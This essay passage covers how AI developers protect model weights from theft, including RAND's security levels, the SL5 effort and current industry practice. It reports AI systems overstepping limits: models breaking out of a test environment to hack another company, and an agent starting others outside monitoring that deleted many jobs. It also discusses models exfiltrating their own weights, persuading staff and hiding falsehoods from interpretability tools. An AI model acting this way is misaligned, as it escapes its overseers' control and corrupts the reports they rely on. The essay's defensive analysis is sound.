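Whether outsiders could detect a theft also depends on how the thief uses the model. Ladish thought, without much confidence, that outsiders could probably recognise a public product running on GPT-4's weights, even if the thief had retrained the model to disguise it. If a state kept a stolen model for its own analysts or hackers, outsiders would have nothing to examine.

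More recent reports describe weak security rather than theft. Three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Access to a company's systems does not necessarily include access to its model weights, but the case suggests that Ladish and Heim's distinction between ordinary attackers and states may be becoming less clear, because AI can now do some of the work that used to require a large and expensive team. In December 2026, the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) covered a report that both companies still lacked adequate protection against state hackers.

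### AI systems as thieves

Apart from its warning about software containers, the 2022 post discusses only human attackers, not an AI system that acts against its developer, for instance by copying its own weights to a computer outside the company. Such a system would have advantages over a foreign hacker, because it already runs on the developer's machines and may need passwords and file access to do its job.

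In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). Breaking into another company is different from a model escaping with its own weights, but developers now have to count their own models among the possible intruders.

Ladish had discussed this problem with Filan two years earlier. He thought many defences against human insiders would also help against an AI system. A developer can divide up permissions so that no single person or system can take the weights, and can search its activity logs for anything odd. He expected these measures to fail against a clever enough AI system, but thought they were well worth having until one existed.

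Persuasion was the difference that worried Ladish most. A human spy is unlikely to talk several colleagues into helping, but an AI system that has worked with people for months might. He thought a developer could contain a system somewhat better at hacking than the best human, even one that could find every zero-day in the software around it, by cutting it off from outside networks and layering other defences. He knew of no equivalent barrier against persuasion, because researchers have to read what the system writes to study it, and anyone monitoring their conversations reads it too.

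One of Ladish's ideas was to have a single person talk to the system and reword its answers for a second person, who would reword them again for a third. Filan said this sounded like an annoying way to get work done, and Ladish agreed. He had more hope for arrangements in which a system would have to persuade many people before it could do serious damage, but he didn't know how anyone would test whether they worked.

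## What protection was recommended, and how much developers have

Ladish and Heim advised AI developers to start on security early, because it is hard to "tack on later". The first steps they listed are cheap: up-to-date devices and software, end-to-end encryption, and strong multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password at login. Login codes sent by text are a weak form of this, because a thief who takes over someone's phone number can receive them. A hardware security key, a small device that checks a website's address before it responds, defeats both that attack and forged login pages.

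Ladish and Heim's other recommendations cost more. They wanted organisations to train staff and check their backgrounds, and they warned that attackers also target employees outside work. Lapsus$, for example, often went after employees' personal accounts to get past their companies' login checks. Suppliers and AI policy researchers needed protection too, since a government could easily use spyware such as Pegasus against them. Ladish and Heim thought that strategically important companies should be about as secure as national governments, though the theft of 22 million US personnel records shows that government security can also fail.

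They also wanted researchers to learn the security mindset. Trusting a software container such as Docker with a dangerous model shows a lack of it, because programs in a container normally share the kernel of the machine they run on, and a model that found a flaw in the kernel could get out. Their examples of defences that can fail under pressure also include training a model using tools that read its internal workings. If the tools show that the model says things it internally represents as false, a researcher could use their output to train it to stop, but the model might only learn to hide its falsehoods from the tools.

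Ladish and Heim offered to advise anyone who asked, but they named few specific defences, so developers could not tell from their post how much security was enough.

### RAND's five security levels

Sella Nevo and five co-authors tried to fill that gap in a 2024 RAND report. They interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion), including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing an employee or seizing a building by force. Attackers had already used most of these methods somewhere. Some use cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

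With the experts' help, the team scored how feasible each method was for five grades of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Each score, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), was for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection. If a method scored above 1 for some grade of attacker, the matching security level had to include defences against it. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker grades and higher for states, so a company that worries only about criminals might overlook them.

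Each of the resulting security levels (SL1 to SL5) includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login; access logs; regular software updates | None specified |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers; hardware security keys; rewards for outsiders who report flaws | None specified |
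| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy; approval by several people for sensitive access; a programme to detect insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; a ban on unauthorised devices | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network; supervised access for everyone; very few trusted suppliers | 8 |

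In confidential computing, the processor keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a good next step, although the technology wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

Experts disagreed more about limiting outgoing data. At one megabit a second, copying a terabyte of weights out of a building would take about three months. The same connection could carry roughly 20,000 words of answers a second, which is plenty for a research team but perhaps too little for a popular product. Some thought such limits would be extremely useful and barely disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

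The layers are there because a state may have zero-days, or techniques years ahead of public knowledge, that defeat any one defence. If an attacker has probability *q* of getting through each layer, and the layers really are independent, the chance of getting through all *n* of them is

*q*ⁿ

With an invented *q* of 50 per cent, that gives 25 per cent for two layers, about 6 per cent for four and 0.4 per cent for eight. Independence is hard to achieve, though. Let *c* be the chance that a single flaw, such as a corrupt administrator, opens every layer at once. The attacker's chance becomes

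*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ

If *c* is only 5 per cent, eight layers leave a 5.4 per cent chance of theft, more than ten times the earlier figure. A ninth layer would barely reduce that chance, so reducing the administrator's powers would help more. The layers also don't protect a forgotten copy of the weights stored outside them.

RAND presented the levels as a rough guide rather than a standard to comply with. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said weights could not be secure unless developers drastically cut that number, for instance to a few dozen. Others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

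RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". A developer could store weights on an isolated network, but nobody had worked out how to serve customers from a model with that much protection. RAND recommended designing special hardware that would hold the weights and allow only narrow kinds of access, and it expected developers to need help from the national security community.

### Work towards SL5

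The SL5 Task Force, led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, is the main effort to make SL5 possible. In *Security*, a talk that May, Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people from across the industry who wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. According to MATS, a research training programme where Thiergart is a mentor, the work has since involved more than 100 specialists, including some from AI developers and the US intelligence community, and her team is building mock SL5 data centres with developers.

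The group's first set of requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), dates from March 2026. It is intended as a standard that developers can update and that reduces their productivity as little as possible. The June 2026 version has 43 controls and aims to protect against states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because these take years to plan. The design keeps weights in enclosed areas whose outgoing connections are physically too slow to carry them away, even if every other defence fails. Where data has to travel between sites, two encryption devices from different suppliers protect it, so that one supplier's mistake or betrayal isn't enough to expose it. This is a practical way to reduce the shared failures that make layered defences less useful.

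Starting with buildings makes sense if existing ones are poorly secured. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo described a 2025 report that found all the new American AI data centres vulnerable to Chinese spying. Its authors said an unredacted version had circulated in the White House.

The Task Force aims for developers to be able to have SL5 running three to six months after deciding to adopt it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It doesn't expect them to operate at SL5 all the time. Waiting saves money while models are not very dangerous, but a developer has to see the danger coming. If it decides only after testing a new model, a state has three to six months to steal that model under weaker protection, and switching to SL5 afterwards won't get the copy back. The institute also thinks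 that, on the present path, AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

### Where developers stand

In February 2024 Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most AI developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, with quite a bit of variation. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. If both estimates are right, the leading developers have moved up by less than one level in almost three years. They may still have done a lot of work. RAND defines the levels by which attackers a developer can stop, so as attackers improve, a developer has to improve too to stay at the same level.

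Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the US National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise score, because an outsider can't easily check how many employees can reach the weights or whether two layers of defence are independent.

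Anthropic's own account nevertheless suggests about the same level of security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, summarises the appendix on weight security. Anthropic designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It put sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of zero-days out of scope, and added that no frontier developer can yet stop them. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so Anthropic's protections sound slightly below SL3, or at SL3 on a generous reading.

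Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. Several match RAND's measures for SL3. The public version of the report blacks out the caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, so outsiders can't tell how completely the controls work.

Anthropic also gives three reasons to expect the job to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and AI is strengthening attackers faster than defences are maturing. The third reason follows from the distillation campaigns. As Anthropic makes it harder to copy a model's abilities by questioning it, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

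An incident in April 2026 supports the 2022 advice about suppliers. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and the contractors never got access to the weights.

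The Hacktron break-in at OpenAI is less clearly a sign of neglect, because Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that it was part of a bug-hunting programme. RAND recommends such programmes from SL2 upwards, because a company would rather learn of a flaw from someone who reports it than from someone who exploits it.

Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that had investigated the industry, said security was "far lower" at developers smaller than giants such as Google and Microsoft (The Washington Times, 2024).

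### What company policies and laws require

Several AI developers have published safety policies that call for stronger protection as models become more dangerous. Anthropic sorts its requirements into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which depend on what a model can do, whereas RAND's levels depend on which attackers the defences can stop. The protections in Anthropic's August report belong to ASL-3.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry, separate from the company's own plans. Anthropic introduced this split in version 3, partly because it might not be able to meet the highest requirements alone, citing RAND's judgement about SL5. The split gives an honest account of what one company can do, but it also means that a developer can keep every promise in its policy and still be unable to stop an attack by a state.

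In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. A reviewer with enough access could settle disputes like the one that followed the Financial Times story.

Legal requirements are less detailed. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, has drafted an example policy based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things,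 how they stop insiders and outsiders from taking unreleased weights. Neither law specifies how capable an attacker the developer must be able to stop.

NIST may provide more specific guidance, as it is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including their weights. The SL5 standard builds on the same catalogue. A regulator could borrow from either the guidance or the standard to define "adequate".

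### Cost, government and whether SL5 can work

In his 2024 talk, Ladish said SL5 might take five years of research and development, a figure he took from RAND's interim report and hoped was too high. He guessed, without much confidence, that it would cost about a third of an AI developer's budget.

A cost that large would badly hurt a developer whose rivals didn't pay it. If progress is proportional to research spending, a developer that moves a third of its budget into security needs 18 months to do a year's work. A nine-month lead over a rival that was equally fast would shrink by a third of a month every month and be gone after 27 months. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because spending on buildings and hardware designs doesn't have to grow in step with a developer's budget, so security's share should fall as budgets rise. But it shows why Ladish expected commercial incentives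 to take developers only to SL3, or perhaps SL4 in some cases.

He concluded that governments had to be involved, partly to test defences. Companies normally hire friendly hackers to look for holes, but the best state hackers are more skilled and can do things that are illegal for private testers, such as placing a spy on the staff or threatening people who maintain outside software. Only a government could imitate such an attack well enough to show whether the defences hold. Governments can also provide armed guards and screen staff more thoroughly than employment law allows companies to. Ladish also thought there was a strong case for centralising the work, since fewer projects would give attackers fewer targets.

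He opposed simply handing the problem to the government. Hackers had broken into the NSA and the FBI too, most of the best defensive engineers worked for technology companies, and public agencies struggled to match their pay. He also feared giving a government sole control of such a powerful technology. He wanted a partnership but had no clear plan for one. The possibilities he mentioned ranged from government-secured computing facilities to partial nationalisation.

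Others have since made similar proposals. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* called for a national effort to reach SL5. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser whom RAND had consulted for its 2024 report, told the Financial Times that AI developers could do much more about security and that someone should require them to. A legal requirement would make rivals pay for security too, at least within one country.

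It would not satisfy people who fear that security will slow American developers down and let China catch up. Harris called this fear "an illusion". His answer is convincing to the extent that theft is likely, since a developer gains little from working faster if its rival can steal the results. It is weaker for measures that take a lot of time and prevent few thefts. The experts RAND consulted couldn't agree on which measures those were at SL4 and SL5.

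AI might bring the cost down. In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, a post for Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris (2024) argued that people who worry about protecting AGI tend to forget that its developers will have powerful AI to help them. He thought this could make security "wildly easier". For instance, an AI system could check every request to use the weights, which no human team has time to do. Ladish also thought AI might give defenders an advantage.

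So far AI is helping both attackers and defenders. In an open letter signed in August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others predicted that AI-assisted attacks would become more common and more complicated in the months ahead. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), they also described a "defenders' window" in which AI could help fix weaknesses that had built up over years.

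Developers are also some way from checking everything. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an AI agent, working on a cluster with very sensitive resources, that started other agents outside the company's monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were missing. This doesn't refute Shlegeris's argument, which is about what more capable systems could do, but a developer would have to close such gaps before relying on AI guards.

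The most pessimistic critics think no amount of money or help would be enough. One online commenter who had worked in high-assurance security wrote that RAND's measures wouldn't stop a state determined to get the weights, and that companies would never adopt them. In the commenter's experience, organisations that heard what real protection required tended to refuse, put in something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. A reader commenting on the 2022 post thought developers could keep out most attackers, but saw no way to stop the strongest states from taking at least the source code. The reader suggested relying on treaties or mutual deterrence instead.

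Ladish didn't think an ordinary small or medium-sized technology company could keep such states out, but he thought an extraordinary effort might. He proposed treating that as an untested hypothesis. A government could help test it by letting its own hackers attack the mock data centres now under construction. The designers would learn what to fix from a successful break-in, but a failed attempt would be weaker evidence, because another state's hackers might know a method that the testers don't.
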